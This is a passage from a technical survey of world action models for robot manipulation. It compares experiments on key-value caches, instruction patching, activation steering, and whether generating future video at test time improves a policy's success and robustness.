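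Another test changed where the generator read old content without changing the content itself. Each key encodes its token's position, and Zhou and colleagues shifted this position sideways in eight videos. The background of the new video moved by 12 to 14 pixels for each token of shift, close to their prediction. The person or animal in the scene appeared to move less, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out that it didn't move at all. Shifting a plate's keys in the same way in a robot policy would test whether the arm reaches for the plate's shifted position.

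In the experiment by Jing and colleagues, the finished frames were identical, so the difference between the next blocks had to come from information in the cache that those frames did not determine. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, the street was visible in the old frames, but their keys and values could, surprisingly, bring it back into a new block that started from noise, despite the current prompt. Replacing those keys and values removed the street but also changed the person. In the 20 videos with people, average facial similarity to a frame from before the change fell from 0.73 to 0.35.

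Neither generator controls a robot, so these results are evidence only about video. A new block depends only on the prompt and the cache, whereas an action token can usually also use a fresh camera image. An action expert may also ignore differences that are clear in generated frames. These results suggest that if someone swapped the two plates halfway through a task, a stored history could make a WAM generate a future with the plates in their old places. The arm might still go to the correct plate by following the new camera image.

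### Slightly outdated caches in a robot policy

In *WAM-Cache*, Ding, He and colleagues (2026) altered the cache that a robot's actions are conditioned on. They wanted to reduce the computation needed to run Fast-WAM, which normally processes the whole camera image before every action chunk. Because most of the table stays still, the method keeps old keys and values for some image tokens and recomputes the rest.

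Ding and colleagues tested three ways to find the tokens that have changed most, which are the obvious ones to recompute. They compared pixels, compared each token's input with the one used when it was last recomputed, and measured how far the token's keys and values had drifted. The third requires the full calculation that the method is meant to avoid, so it only shows how well such a rule could work. The table shows success on the 50 tasks of RoboTwin 2.0 in clean scenes.

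| Rule for choosing tokens | Share recomputed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 100% | 90.2% |
| Attention from the actions, plus change in input | 58% | 88.4% |
| Attention from the actions | 64% | 81.5% |
| True drift in keys and values | 60% | 65.3% |
| Change in input | 62% | 60.6% |
| Change in pixels | 63% | 60.4% |
| Random | 57% | 26.9% |

In all these tests, the policy could reuse a token's keys and values for at most two consecutive chunks. Even so, selecting tokens at random lowered performance by 63 percentage points, while the best rule lowered it by less than two and recomputed almost the same number of tokens. The actions clearly depend on up-to-date information in particular places.

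A simple calculation shows why drift was a poor guide. An action token receives the weighted average $\sum_i w_i v_i$, where $w_i$ is its attention to token $i$ and $v_i$ is that token's value. If the stored values are wrong by $\delta_i$ and the weights stay the same, the error is

$$\sum_i w_i\,\delta_i.$$

A shadow moving across the wall might produce a drift of 1 but receive a weight of 0.001, contributing 0.001 to the error. The edge of the cup might drift by 0.1 but receive a weight of 0.05, contributing 0.005, five times as much as the shadow. Ding and colleagues give the example of a grasp, during which the object hardly moves but its exact position determines the next action.

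This calculation ignores the effect of outdated keys on the attention weights. It also ignores that recomputed tokens still attend to outdated ones, so their new keys and values differ slightly from those a full calculation would give. The calculation implies that attention alone should be an imperfect guide to which tokens to recompute, because a token that receives a lot of attention may not have changed. Consistent with this, adding a small allowance for changed tokens raised success by seven points. Ranking tokens by the product of attention and drift would test the explanation most directly, but none of these rules does that.

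Ding and colleagues took the attention weights from the previous chunk, which could be out of date when the robot moved to a new part of the task. This may explain why most of the loss on LIBERO came from its long tasks, where success fell from 93.8% to 90.4%.

Errors also built up in tokens that the method never selected. When Ding and colleagues removed the limit of two reuses, success under the best rule fell from 88.4% to 80.7%. With the limit in place, the method succeeded in 33 of 40 trials on a real robot arm, and the ordinary policy succeeded in 34.

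Fast-WAM's actions have no generated future to draw on, so we can't tell from these results whether one would have made up for the outdated cache. To test this, one could take a WAM that does generate a future, compute that future from the latest camera image, and give the action tokens outdated keys and values for the image. If success stayed high, the future would be supplying the missing information. If success fell as sharply as in Fast-WAM, the actions would probably need their own direct view of the scene.

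### Keeping only the tokens that matter

In *CausalWAM*, Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2026) hid tokens instead of letting them go out of date. They started from Cosmos 3 Nano, which generates future video and actions together, and added a second route from the conditioning to the actions. There, a router scores the instruction and observed-frame tokens for each action token, and training rewards it for concentrating on a few of them. The original route, through which the action tokens can attend to everything, stays open.

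Cheng and colleagues tested whether the selected tokens were enough by restricting which visual tokens the actions of one trained policy could read. They ran the test on the four RoboCasa365 tasks where the policy did best.

| Task | All visual tokens | Selected tokens only | As many random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move object from sink to counter | 74% | 63% | 28% |
| Move object from toaster to counter | 72% | 61% | 21% |
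| Open drawer | 70% | 59% | 33% |
| Open stand mixer | 69% | 58% | 16% |
| Average | 71.3% | 60.3% | 24.5% |

The policy kept about 85% of its success with the selected tokens and about a third with random ones. As in WAM-Cache, the choice of tokens mattered far more than their number. Even with the selected tokens, the policy lost 11 points on every task, which shows that its actions normally use something outside them. These were the policy's four best tasks, so the selected tokens might be less sufficient on other tasks.

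The selected tokens can carry information about other parts of the scene. By the time an action token reads the cup's keys and values, the cup's token may have attended to the plates and the rest of the table. Covering everything else in the camera image would be a much harsher test, because it would also remove this information.

It is also unclear whether the actions could read the future tokens. Cheng and colleagues describe the actions as seeing "only the routed tokens", and the router never selects future tokens. Taken literally, this means that the policy kept most of its success without reading any future tokens. If the restriction applied only to the observed frames, the actions could still read future tokens that had attended to the whole scene. The result with random tokens would then be more revealing, because success fell to 24.5% even with access to a future computed from the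 full image.

Cheng and colleagues also have a theoretical reason for limiting what the actions read. They imagine that the scene consists of a number of hidden variables, only some of which cause the demonstrated action. Let $I_i$ be the set of variables that really determine the $i$-th component of the action, and let $\hat I_i$ be the set on which a trained model's action depends. Under their assumptions, a model that fits the demonstrations perfectly must satisfy

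$$|\hat I_i|\ge|I_i|.$$

The model may therefore depend on irrelevant variables, such as the colour of the tablecloth, and still imitate perfectly. If training also forces it to use no more variables than the true rule does, it will use the same variables as the rule, though it may label them differently. This guarantee doesn't carry over to the robot policy, because the original route is still available and training penalises only the router for spreading its attention.

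A test of this idea used an artificial problem with 20 hidden variables, four of which determined the action. Setting the four variables that the method selected to zero multiplied the error by about 55 on average, while setting all the others to zero multiplied it by about 1.7. Both figures varied considerably between training runs, but the difference is large enough to show that the model used the selected variables.

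### Where an instruction enters the action

The cup experiment depends on the instruction actually affecting the robot's movements. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, studied this in π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, two VLAs that generate actions by denoising but do not generate video. They took 10,000 recorded steps from LIBERO and altered the instructions by substituting synonyms, more general words, opposite directions or objects that were not in the scene, or by deleting the text.

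They then used activation patching to put the state from the original run back into the altered run, one layer of the action expert at a time. The states they patched come just after the attention step, so they already include what the action tokens have read from the keys and values. The measure was the change in the denoising error $\mathcal M$, calculated against the original demonstration:

$$\mathcal M(\text{altered run with original state})-\mathcal M(\text{altered run}).$$

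Because this takes a separate run for every layer, Wulff and Cangelosi also estimated the effects with attribution patching. This method multiplies the difference between the two states by the slope of the error, which assumes that the network responds linearly. The estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the real effects for GR00T N1.7, but only 0.09 for π0.5. Attribution patching would therefore be risky in the cup experiment, where the arm might switch from one plate to the other only when the change passes a threshold.

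Reversing directions, for example by changing "left plate" to "right plate", had the largest estimated effects in the early layers of both models. Of these tests, this one is the most similar to the choice between the red and blue plates. In GR00T N1.7, naming an object that was not in the scene had almost the same effect as using a synonym. The model may have relied on the image to work out which object to move.

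The models also differed in where the instruction had its effect. In GR00T N1.7, the effect was concentrated in the first ten or so layers, while in π0.5 it appeared in the earliest layers, around layer 6 and again towards the end. An experiment that exchanged keys and values at only a few layers could miss most of the effect in one model and capture it in the other.

In GR00T N1.7, reversing a direction barely changed the overall pattern of internal states, although its estimated effect on the action was among the largest. As in WAM-Cache, the size of an internal change was a poor guide to its effect on the action.

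Because error is measured against the recorded demonstration, a policy that correctly follows the altered instruction "right plate" will have a larger error if the demonstration goes left. The results therefore show that the instruction influences the action, but not that the policy understands it. The signs of the effects are also hard to interpret. Under the formula, a negative value means that the original state reduced the error, but in the discussion of the later layers, it means that the altered instruction helped.

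Wulff and Cangelosi compare their results with a study by Bryce Grant, Xijia Zhao and Peng Wang, who found that injecting visual activations from an ordinary run could make VLAs behave almost normally without an instruction. A policy may not need the text much on a benchmark where the scene largely reveals the task. The cup experiment should therefore use scenes where both plates are equally plausible and training has included both instructions.

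### Steering three WAMs

An experimenter can also add a chosen direction to a network's internal states. In *Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control*, Hong, Skifstad and colleagues (2026) did this to help WAMs cope with a moved camera, a different gripper starting position or a noisy image. Adding a direction at one layer changes the keys and values at later layers, since the network computes them from those states.

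The first test checked whether ordinary and disturbed inputs produced clearly different states in three models: Cosmos-Policy, DiT4DiT and LingBot-VA. For each model, it averaged the states over token positions, found the three main directions in which the paired states differed, and tried to separate the two groups with a plane. The test used only three dimensions because, with thousands, a plane can almost always separate a small number of examples.

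The groups were often easy to separate in Cosmos-Policy and DiT4DiT, although this depended on the task and the disturbance. In LingBot-VA, they overlapped heavily. Hong and colleagues therefore predicted that the first two models would be easier to steer. In their interventions, steering made both models more robust but had only a weak effect on LingBot-VA, as predicted.

This suggests that results from one WAM may not carry over to another, even when the disturbance is the same. It doesn't show whether the improvement came through the conditioning cache or the generated future. In a model that processes observations, future video and actions together, a change to the shared states can affect all three. Steering the observed frames' tokens and the future frames' tokens separately would begin to distinguish the two routes.

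The poor separation in LingBot-VA may also be an artifact of averaging over token positions, which can erase information that depends on where a token is, such as the direction in which the camera has moved. Wulff and Cangelosi note that Grant, Zhao and Wang found that this kind of averaging destroyed information VLAs needed for their actions. LingBot-VA could therefore represent the disturbance clearly at individual positions even though its averaged states look much the same.

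## Does performance fall when no future is generated at test time?

On standard benchmarks, WAMs that generate no future succeed about as often as similar ones that do. Policies built on Fast-WAM do clearly worse without a generated future when the camera has moved, when there are few demonstrations or when the task is new. A single pass over noise at future positions closes most of this gap, so these policies don't seem to need finished future frames. Other training losses and pretrained networks have also produced robust policies with no future to read.

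### Two possible benefits

Video prediction could help a robot in two ways. Learning to predict video may give the network better features of the current image, which the policy can use to choose actions even if it generates no future video at test time. Generating a future at test time may also help the policy choose actions.

To separate these benefits, an experimenter can train three policies on the same data, starting from the same pretrained network. One learns to predict video and generates a future when it acts. One learns to predict video but generates nothing when it acts. One does neither. With $S$ for the success rate, the two benefits are

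$$\underbrace{S_{\text{training only}}-S_{\text{neither}}}_{\text{better features}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\underbrace{S_{\text{both}}-S_{\text{training only}}}_{\text{guidance}}.$$

Even the policy that does neither usually starts from a network pretrained on internet footage to generate video, so the first difference measures only what the policy gains from predicting robot video.

### Fast-WAM and its variants

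Yuan and colleagues made this comparison with two kinds of future-generating policy, one that refines video and actions together and one that generates the video first.

| Policy | Video loss in training | Future at test time | RoboTwin 2.0 | LIBERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-WAM | Yes | None | 91.8% | 97.6% |
| Joint variant | Yes | Refined with the actions | 90.6% | 98.5% |
| Video-first variant | Yes | Generated before the actions | 91.3% | 98.0% |
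| Fast-WAM without video loss | No | None | 83.8% | 93.5% |

Removing the video loss from training lowered the success rate by 8.0 points on RoboTwin and 4.1 on LIBERO. Generating a future at test time changed it by between −1.2 and +0.9 points. The largest gain, on LIBERO, equals 18 more successes in 2,000 trials.

In towel-folding trials on a real robot, the policy trained without the video loss succeeded only 10% of the time. The other three did far better and were fairly close to each other. The video-first variant succeeded most often, but Fast-WAM finished sooner. Fast-WAM computed an action chunk in 190 milliseconds, compared with 810 for the video-first variant.

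The RoboTwin averages conceal some large differences. The table below averages each task's clean and randomised scores.

| Task | Fast-WAM | Joint | Video-first | No video loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press stapler | 93.5% | 51.0% | 53.5% | 80.0% |
| Place can in basket | 70.0% | 36.5% | 32.5% | 72.0% |
| Open microwave | 53.5% | 8.5% | 53.5% | 49.0% |
| Average of the other 47 tasks | 93.1% | 94.3% | 94.1% | 84.9% |

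On the first two tasks, both policies that generate a future did much worse than even the policy that never learned to predict video. On the other 47, they did about a point better than Fast-WAM. The three tasks left out of those 47 stand out only in hindsight, so the small lead on the 47 is weak evidence that generating futures helps. But the similar averages clearly don't mean the policies behave alike.

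### GigaWorld-Policy

GigaWorld-Policy can use its actions to predict future video but can't use that video to predict the actions, so generating the video is optional. Ye and colleagues varied how many future frames the policy learned to predict for each chunk of 48 actions, then measured success on a real robot.

| Frames predicted in training | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
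| Success | 60% | 76% | 80% | 83% | 78% | 76% |

The paper's text gives 65% instead of 60% for the policy that predicted no frames, but the gain from the video loss is large either way. The differences among the other policies are probably too small to interpret, since each of the four real-robot tasks had only 20 trials.

Ye and colleagues also trained a version in which all tokens could attend to each other, so the actions could read the future video. It scored 81%, compared with 83% for the usual design. This is some evidence that guidance doesn't help, but a difference of ten points could easily go undetected in 80 trials.

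Training on video prediction before the policy learned any actions also helped. Ye and colleagues first trained the network to predict video, using about 10,000 hours of robot recordings and first-person human footage. Without this stage, success fell from 83% to 57%, even though the network still started from a general video generator.

GigaWorld-Policy took 360 milliseconds per decision, while Motus, a WAM that generates video when it acts, took 3,231 on the same type of GPU. Motus did slightly better in simulation (88% against 86%) and worse on the real robot (76% against 83%). The two systems differ in many ways, so this comparison can't show what generating the future contributes.

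### Why the current observation might be enough

The argument for not generating a future at test time is that it adds no information beyond the policy's inputs, and mistakes in it can lead to wrong actions. If the network has already learned during training which features of the current image indicate what will happen next, the action part can use those features directly.

The results of Yuan and colleagues fit this account. On two benchmarks, two ways of generating a future barely improved performance on average, while training with the video loss helped consistently. A faster policy can also observe the scene more often and correct its mistakes sooner, which Ye and colleagues give as a reason their policy outperformed Motus on the real robot. This benefit of speed doesn't show up in a simulator that pauses while the policy computes.

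LIBERO and RoboTwin test policies in conditions much like those in the training data, which weakens this case. If the network learned which features matter in familiar scenes but not in others, performance might still fall in unfamiliar scenes when no future is generated.

### Changed scenes, few demonstrations and new tasks

*What Makes World Action Models Generalize?* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2026) compares two policies that follow Fast-WAM's architecture and training settings and differ only in whether action tokens can attend to future video tokens. The policy that allows this refines video and actions together, while the other has no future tokens when it acts.

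| Test | Actions read the future | Actions don't | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | 97.75% | 96.85% | 0.90 |
| LIBERO-Plus | 67.72% | 53.75% | 13.97 |
| LIBERO with 10 demonstrations per task | 96.95% | 88.50% | 8.45 |
| New tasks, no data | 6.25% | 2.10% | 4.15 |
| New tasks, video without actions | 69.90% | 5.90% | 64.00 |

For the new tasks, Zhou and colleagues trained on three of LIBERO's four suites, holding out each suite in turn. In the last row, the video expert also learned from videos of the held-out tasks, but the policy never saw the matching actions.

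The 64-point difference is the most revealing result. The video expert could learn from these videos what an arm doing the new task looks like. If the action part can read the predicted future, it can use what it learned from other tasks about which movements produce such a future. With only the current image, it has to infer new movements from features it never learned to connect with them.

On the same test in RoboTwin, the policy that reads the future scored 47.3% and Fast-WAM scored 4.8%. LingBot-VA, which also generates a future, scored 1.1%. With ten demonstrations per RoboTwin task, LingBot-VA scored 3.9% and the joint policy scored 35.0%. Being able to read a generated future therefore does not guarantee generalisation.

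Zhao and colleagues ran a similar comparison for Faster-WAM, which computes actions from the features of one pass over noise. Faster-WAM also changes how the two experts are connected. Its action expert attends to video features at only eight of its 30 layers, and each of these features combines keys and values from several video layers. To find out whether these changes explained Faster-WAM's robustness, Zhao and colleagues retrained it from scratch without the future positions.

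| Policy | Future positions | LIBERO-Plus | Camera moved | Sensor noise | Instruction reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-WAM | None | 49.1% | 18.8% | 29.8% | 70.1% |
| Faster-WAM, current image only | None | 51.0% | 16.3% | 33.0% | 77.1% |
| Joint WAM | Denoised with the actions | 66.3% | 37.5% | 47.3% | 93.0% |
| Faster-WAM | One pass over noise | 73.6% | 53.8% | 63.6% | 94.7% |

Without the future positions, Faster-WAM did little better than Fast-WAM, so the different connections between the experts explain little of its advantage. Including the future positions raised the score by 22.6 points overall. It also raised the score by almost 18 points when only the wording of the instruction had changed, so the future positions do more than compensate for a poor camera image.

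Zhou and colleagues found that the joint policy beat Fast-WAM by 14 points on LIBERO-Plus, and Zhao and colleagues found a 17-point gap. Both results are similar to the larger of the gaps that Tang and colleagues found in their matched pairs, so one lucky training run is unlikely to explain the advantage. However, all three groups used Fast-WAM's design, so a weakness in that design could affect all their results. The standard LIBERO scores that Zhao and colleagues list for Fast-WAM and the joint policy match the published ones in every suite, so they probably aren't an independent replication of the near-tie on ordinary tasks.

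Both groups saw the same pattern on real robots. Zhao and colleagues tested each policy on strawberry picking in 90 trials, 30 each with new backgrounds, new lighting and distracting objects. Fast-WAM succeeded in 45.6% of trials, the joint policy in 55.6% and Faster-WAM in 71.1%. Fast-WAM and the joint policy differed by only nine trials, so that gap could be due to chance.

Zhou and colleagues had a robot put objects away in a specified order, a task for which it had seen video but no actions. The policy without future positions succeeded in 10.0% of trials and the joint policy in 68.9%. Simple-WAM, which reads one pass over noise, succeeded in 87.8%.

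### Looking three seconds ahead

*GlanceWAM* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026) found a benefit from foresight on RoboCasa, using a different video generator and a different way of reading the generated future. Its policy generates a single frame, called the lookahead, that depicts the scene about three seconds ahead. The policy keeps the lookahead as a latent and uses it for roughly four action chunks. The action part also receives the time remaining until the moment the lookahead depicts.

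In training, the action part reads a recorded frame from a random moment up to three seconds ahead, so it learns to use a future frame from any point in that range. The video network learns to predict the frame three seconds ahead, and the attention mask prevents it from copying the recorded frame.

Wang and colleagues tested the policy on 24 tasks in new kitchens with new objects, running 50 trials per task. It succeeded in 72.2% of trials, compared with 64.4% for a policy trained to predict video but given no lookahead. Reading features at four layers instead of one accounted for 0.7 points of this 7.8-point gain. The 7.1-point gain when both policies read a single layer is the better estimate of what the lookahead contributes. Two repeats of the lookahead policy scored 71.4% and 71.2%, and longer training did not raise the policy without lookahead much above 64%.

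The benefit of the lookahead depended on its length. The policy succeeded in 66.3% of trials with a lookahead of 1.4 seconds, 71.6% with 3.0 seconds and 71.1% with 3.8 seconds. Learning to predict further ahead also raised the success rate of the policy without a lookahead, from 63.1% to 65.7%. When each policy uses its best horizon, the difference is about six percentage points.

The scene changes little during one action chunk. Wang and colleagues argue that foresight is more useful when it shows where the robot should end up, and the results support this. Their argument may also help explain why Yuan and colleagues saw almost no average gain, since their futures covered only one action chunk.

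Generating a lookahead with ten denoising steps takes 479 milliseconds, but this happens in the background while the robot moves. Computing an action chunk takes 48 milliseconds. In most of the simulated tests, the simulator paused during generation. When Wang and colleagues let generation overlap with movement instead, success changed by only half a point, so delays don't seem to cancel the benefit of the lookahead.

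### Learning from the future without generating it

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?*, question whether the network needs to generate video even in training. Their recipe, the Just Action Model (JAM), adds a small prediction head to the policy during training. From features of the current image, the head predicts how a frozen encoder will represent the recorded future. If $g$ is the encoder's representation and $\hat g$ the prediction, the loss is

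$$1-\cos(\hat g,g),$$

averaged over image positions and future times. The error adjusts the network that produces the current image's features. The system then discards the head, so the finished policy has no future to read.

Yu and colleagues applied this loss to two existing designs, Fast-WAM and ImageWAM. ImageWAM starts from an image-editing model and learns to generate one future image. They trained each design with different future losses, then tested each resulting policy on 1,506 altered tasks from LIBERO-Plus, with one trial per task. All the policies acted without generating a future.

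| Loss in addition to the action loss | Fast-WAM design | ImageWAM design |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6% | 61.4% |
| Generate future frames | 55.3% | 65.3% |
| Predict current features from a pretrained network | 44.6% | 69.7% |
| Predict future features from a pretrained network | 55.6% | 80.0% |
| Predict future features from a random network | 58.6% | 72.5% |
| Predict future latents from the autoencoder | 64.5% | 76.4% |

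Predicting future features from a pretrained network worked at least as well as generating future frames, and much better in the ImageWAM design. In both designs, scores were more than ten points higher when the target features came from the future instead of the present, so the benefit came largely from learning about what happens next. Even a frozen network with random weights provided useful targets, because its output still depends on the recorded future. The highest scores may be slightly too high, since they come from the best of several variants compared on the same test.

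JAM also works with a vision-language model that was not trained to generate images. With Qwen3.5-2B, adding the future loss raised success from 77.0% to 81.1%. Even the 77.0% policy, which was trained only to predict actions, did better than the joint WAMs, which scored 66% to 68% on LIBERO-Plus. The tests used different sets of trials, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap. The choice of pretrained network can evidently matter as much as whether the policy has a future to read.

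### Test conditions, denoising steps or training?

Yuan et al., Zhou et al. and Zhao et al. all compared Fast-WAM with a joint version of the same design, so much of their disagreement can be explained by whether the robot was tested in familiar conditions. GlanceWAM's gain fits this pattern, because the kitchens in its tests were also new to the policy.

However, LIBERO is so easy for these policies that it can't show a large benefit. In the comparison by Zhou and colleagues, the policy that reads the future failed 29% less often on LIBERO (2.25% against 3.15%) and 30% less often on LIBERO-Plus (32.28% against 46.25%), so the future reduced failures by about the same proportion in familiar and unfamiliar conditions. RoboTwin leaves more room for improvement, but the joint policy failed slightly more often than Fast-WAM there. LIBERO's high success rates therefore can't fully explain why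 the future seemed to make no difference.

The number of denoising steps has little effect on performance. Zhou and colleagues took a trained joint policy, ran its video expert for only some of the usual ten steps, and kept the resulting features while the policy finished refining its actions. On LIBERO's spatial tasks, the policy with a single video pass over pure noise beat the policy without future tokens by 26 points under perturbation and by 90 on new tasks with video. The other nine steps added at most two points in any of the four tests.

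These future positions might help only by letting the network do more computation. Zhou and colleagues trained versions in which the positions held learned vectors or zeros instead of noise. Success under perturbation fell from 87.5% to 59.8% with learned vectors and 65.3% with zeros, so extra positions alone are not enough. However, some of the drop could be due to unfamiliar inputs, because the pretrained video generator had learned to predict video from noise and had never received learned vectors or zeros in its place.

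In GlanceWAM, generating the lookahead in one step gave 71.2% success, compared with 71.5% for ten steps and 69.8% for 30. Unlike Simple-WAM, GlanceWAM produces a future latent even with one step. As with actions, that single step gives the network's estimate of the clean latent. Starting from pure noise, a perfectly trained network's estimate is the average of all the futures that could follow, so it tends to look blurred. It can still show roughly where the arm and objects should be, which seems to be enough for these tasks.

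Training matters more than the number of steps. JAM raised the Fast-WAM design to 64.5% without any future at test time, close to the joint policies on its subset of LIBERO-Plus. But JAM hardly helped when the camera had moved. The Fast-WAM design then scored 25.4%, compared with about 37% for the joint policies and about 55% for the two policies that read one pass over noise. The ImageWAM design trained with JAM scored 83.8% on the same type of change, also without a future. The future positions therefore seem to compensate for a weakness of the Fast-WAM design that another pretrained network may not have.

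Speeds are also hard to compare across papers. Fast-WAM takes 190, 62 and 321 milliseconds per action chunk in three papers that each used a different type of GPU. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, Simple-WAM took 75 milliseconds, Fast-WAM 62 and the joint policy 287. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, Faster-WAM was faster than Fast-WAM (253 milliseconds against 321) because its action expert reads the video features at fewer layers. A policy can therefore keep future positions without being slow.

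### What retraining cannot show

Most of these experiments train a new policy without a future, which shows what such a policy can learn to do but not whether an existing policy uses the future it generates. Suppose one policy learns to find the red plate from its generated future, while another has no future and learns to find it from the camera image. If both succeed in 98% of trials, the experiment finds no difference, yet the first policy might fail completely if its future were taken away.

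The reverse error is also possible. A policy may beat its retrained counterpart because their weights differ, even if it makes little use of its generated future when acting.

GlanceWAM allows a direct comparison because Wang and colleagues also removed the lookahead from a policy that had learned to use it. Let $\theta_f$ be the weights of that policy, $\theta_0$ the weights of the policy trained without a lookahead, and $f$ the lookahead. The two differences, in percentage points, are

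$$\underbrace{S(\theta_f,f)-S(\theta_0,\varnothing)}_{71.5-64.4\,=\,7.1}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\underbrace{S(\theta_f,f)-S(\theta_f,\varnothing)}_{71.5-61.6\,=\,9.9}.$$

Replacing the policy's lookahead with zeros reduced its performance by more than its advantage over a policy trained without a lookahead, perhaps because the latter had learned to get more from the current image. In a repeat of the zeroing test, the loss was 8.6 points, so the loss and the advantage may be closer than these figures suggest.

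Zeros could also disrupt the policy just because they are abnormal inputs. Wang and colleagues dropped the lookahead from 10% of the training examples, but this may not have been enough to prepare the policy for its absence. In another test, they kept the correct lookahead but always labeled it as one frame away in the input to the action part. Success fell to 61.8%, almost the same as with zeros. The policy evidently needs the correct timing of the lookahead as well as its content.

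## Can a cache hold predictive information when no future is produced?

A cache can hold predictive information, and in one system the robot's success clearly depends on it. In *iWAM*, Kapoor, Sobol Mark and colleagues (2026) trained two policies on the same frozen video model. The policy that could read activations the model computes at future positions in a single pass succeeded in 93.3% of simulated trials, while the policy that could read only the current frame's activations succeeded in 1.7%. Neither policy produced a future frame. The evidence from ForeWAM, MT-WAM and ImageWAM is less direct, because their experiments either changed the video model's training too or never removed the predictive part.

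A cache, like a generated future, adds no information beyond the policy's inputs, but it can make a forecast easier to read. The cache is predictive if the network has already done some of the forecasting, such as estimating where a cup will be in two seconds.

### From noise to a forecast in one pass

ForeWAM makes one pass over the current frame and noise, using one latent frame for the present and two for the next 32 time steps. At every layer, the tokens at the two future positions attend to the current frame and to each other, and they also receive the instruction and the robot's joint positions. The current frame's tokens do not attend to the future positions, so their keys and values contain no information from those positions.

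At the future positions, the video loss trains the network to predict the direction from the noise to the real future, so the keys and values there may contain some estimate of the coming scene.

As with GlanceWAM's one-step lookahead, this estimate can be no more specific than an average of the possible futures. To see why, let $v$ be the future latents, $\epsilon_v$ the noise and $c$ the conditioning. In training, the noise is independent of the real future, so at pure noise the best prediction of the direction is

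$$\mathbb E[v-\epsilon_v\mid \epsilon_v,c]=\mathbb E[v\mid c]-\epsilon_v.$$

Adding this to the noise gives the average future, $\mathbb E[v\mid c]$. Kapoor and colleagues point out that the result is the same whichever noise the system draws. If the instruction specifies the red plate, the average can still show the arm moving there. If the instruction is only "put the cup on a plate", the average blends the futures for both plates, and drawing different noise won't select one of them.

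This argument covers only the network's output, and the inner layers could represent the two outcomes separately before averaging them. But the video loss doesn't train the network to associate each noise sample with one future, so the action expert can't rely on the noise to choose a plate.

### ForeWAM's future positions

A forecast of the whole scene includes much that doesn't matter for the next movement, so Huang and colleagues added 16 learned tokens, called dynamics registers, that read the current frame and the future positions. During training, a frozen teacher network compares the current camera image with the one recorded 32 steps later and summarises the change as a latent action, which is a set of 32 numbers. The registers learn to predict this latent action, and the actions can read the registers' keys and values.

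To separate the two ideas, Huang and colleagues trained four policies with the same 30-layer video network, a 30-layer action expert and matched settings. The table shows each policy's success on LIBERO-Plus.

| Latent-action loss | Actions read future positions | All changes | Camera moved | Sensor noise | New background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 53.6% | 37.0% | 50.1% | 49.3% |
| Yes | No | 54.8% | 49.0% | 50.8% | 48.5% |
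| No | Yes | 58.5% | 37.8% | 61.5% | 65.7% |
| Yes | Yes | 76.7% | 64.6% | 77.7% | 74.1% |

Access to the future positions alone added 4.9 points, and the latent-action loss alone added 1.2. Together they added 23.1, so most of the gain appeared only when the policy had both. Huang and colleagues used one training seed, and three papers report LIBERO-Plus scores of 48.1%, 49.9% and 51.5% for Fast-WAM itself. Variation between training runs could therefore explain much of the 4.9-point gain, but almost certainly not the 23.1-point gain.

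Future positions alone helped Faster-WAM by 22.6 points, much more than they helped ForeWAM. One possible reason is that ForeWAM's video model has only 1.3 billion parameters, so its single pass may give a poorer forecast. The latent-action teacher also learned from outside robot data, so some of ForeWAM's combined gain may come from there.

It is also unclear whether the future positions hold a forecast. ForeWAM runs the video network twice per training example, once with the noisy recorded future for the video and latent-action losses, and once with pure noise for the action loss. This keeps the action expert from ever reading features of the recorded future. But the action loss also trains the video network, through the keys and values that the action expert reads. The network could therefore learn to use the future positions as extra capacity for planning movements, without predicting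 the scene.

When Huang and colleagues cut ForeWAM's action expert to a single layer that reads only the video network's last layer, the success rate was 77.6%, about the same as with 30 layers. A one-layer Fast-WAM with the same video model scored 57.9%. ForeWAM's video network seems to do much of the work of choosing an action before the action expert reads anything, but that work could be either forecasting or planning.

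### iWAM's matched noise

Kapoor and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by training the video model first and then freezing it. The action loss cannot change what the future positions contain, so anything useful there comes from learning to predict video.

They also address the averaging problem. If a video model generates a future in many small steps, each noise sample leads to one particular future, and running the steps backwards recovers the noise from the future. iWAM's video model learns to make this journey in large steps. For any two noise levels $s$ and $r$, it predicts an average direction $u$ such that

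$$x^{(r)}=x^{(s)}+(r-s)\,u(x^{(s)},s,r,c),$$

where $x^{(0)}$ is pure noise and $x^{(1)}$ is the finished future. In training, one large step has to match two half-steps, and a step in one direction has to agree with the step back.

The action expert then learns as follows:

1. The frozen model converts the recorded future into its matching noise.
2. The model starts from that noise and makes one evaluation towards the future.
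3. The action expert reads the activations from this evaluation and learns to predict the recorded actions.

When the robot acts, there is no recorded future, so iWAM draws random noise and carries out only the single evaluation.

Matching the noise to the demonstration matters when demonstrations differ. Suppose a demonstrator chose the red plate, but randomly drawn noise corresponds to a future in which the arm goes to the blue one. The action expert would be trained on features of one future and actions from another, and would learn not to rely on those features. With matched noise, the features and actions both correspond to choosing the red plate.

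Kapoor and colleagues tested policies trained on DROID in three simulated pick-and-place tasks, with 120 trials per policy in new environments. They also trained policies on LIBERO and tested them on LIBERO-PRO, which changes the objects, their positions, the wording of the instruction or the task itself. The last column averages the results across these four kinds of change.

| What the actions read | DROID simulation | LIBERO, unchanged | LIBERO-PRO changes |
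|---|---|---|---|
| Current frame only | 1.7% | 97.6% | 51.3% |
| One pass, random noise in training | Under 3% | 98.8% | 54.9% |
| One pass, matched noise in training (iWAM) | 93.3% | 99.0% | 54.0% |
| Generated future | 96.7% | 98.5% | 54.4% |

On DROID, the current-frame policy, iWAM and the policy with a generated future used the same frozen video model. The first two also used the same data and the same training procedure for the action expert. The current-frame policy succeeded in 2 trials and iWAM in 112, a gap that chance can't explain. An ordinary Fast-WAM, which trains its video model and action expert together, also reached only 9.2%, so freezing the video model isn't why the current-frame policy failed.

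The two policies still differ in guidance, a setting that makes a video model's prediction follow the instruction more closely. iWAM uses strong guidance, and Kapoor and colleagues note that Fast-WAM has no equivalent setting when the robot acts. Some of the gap could arise because the instruction influences iWAM more strongly, which would fit their observation that Fast-WAM often handled the wrong object.

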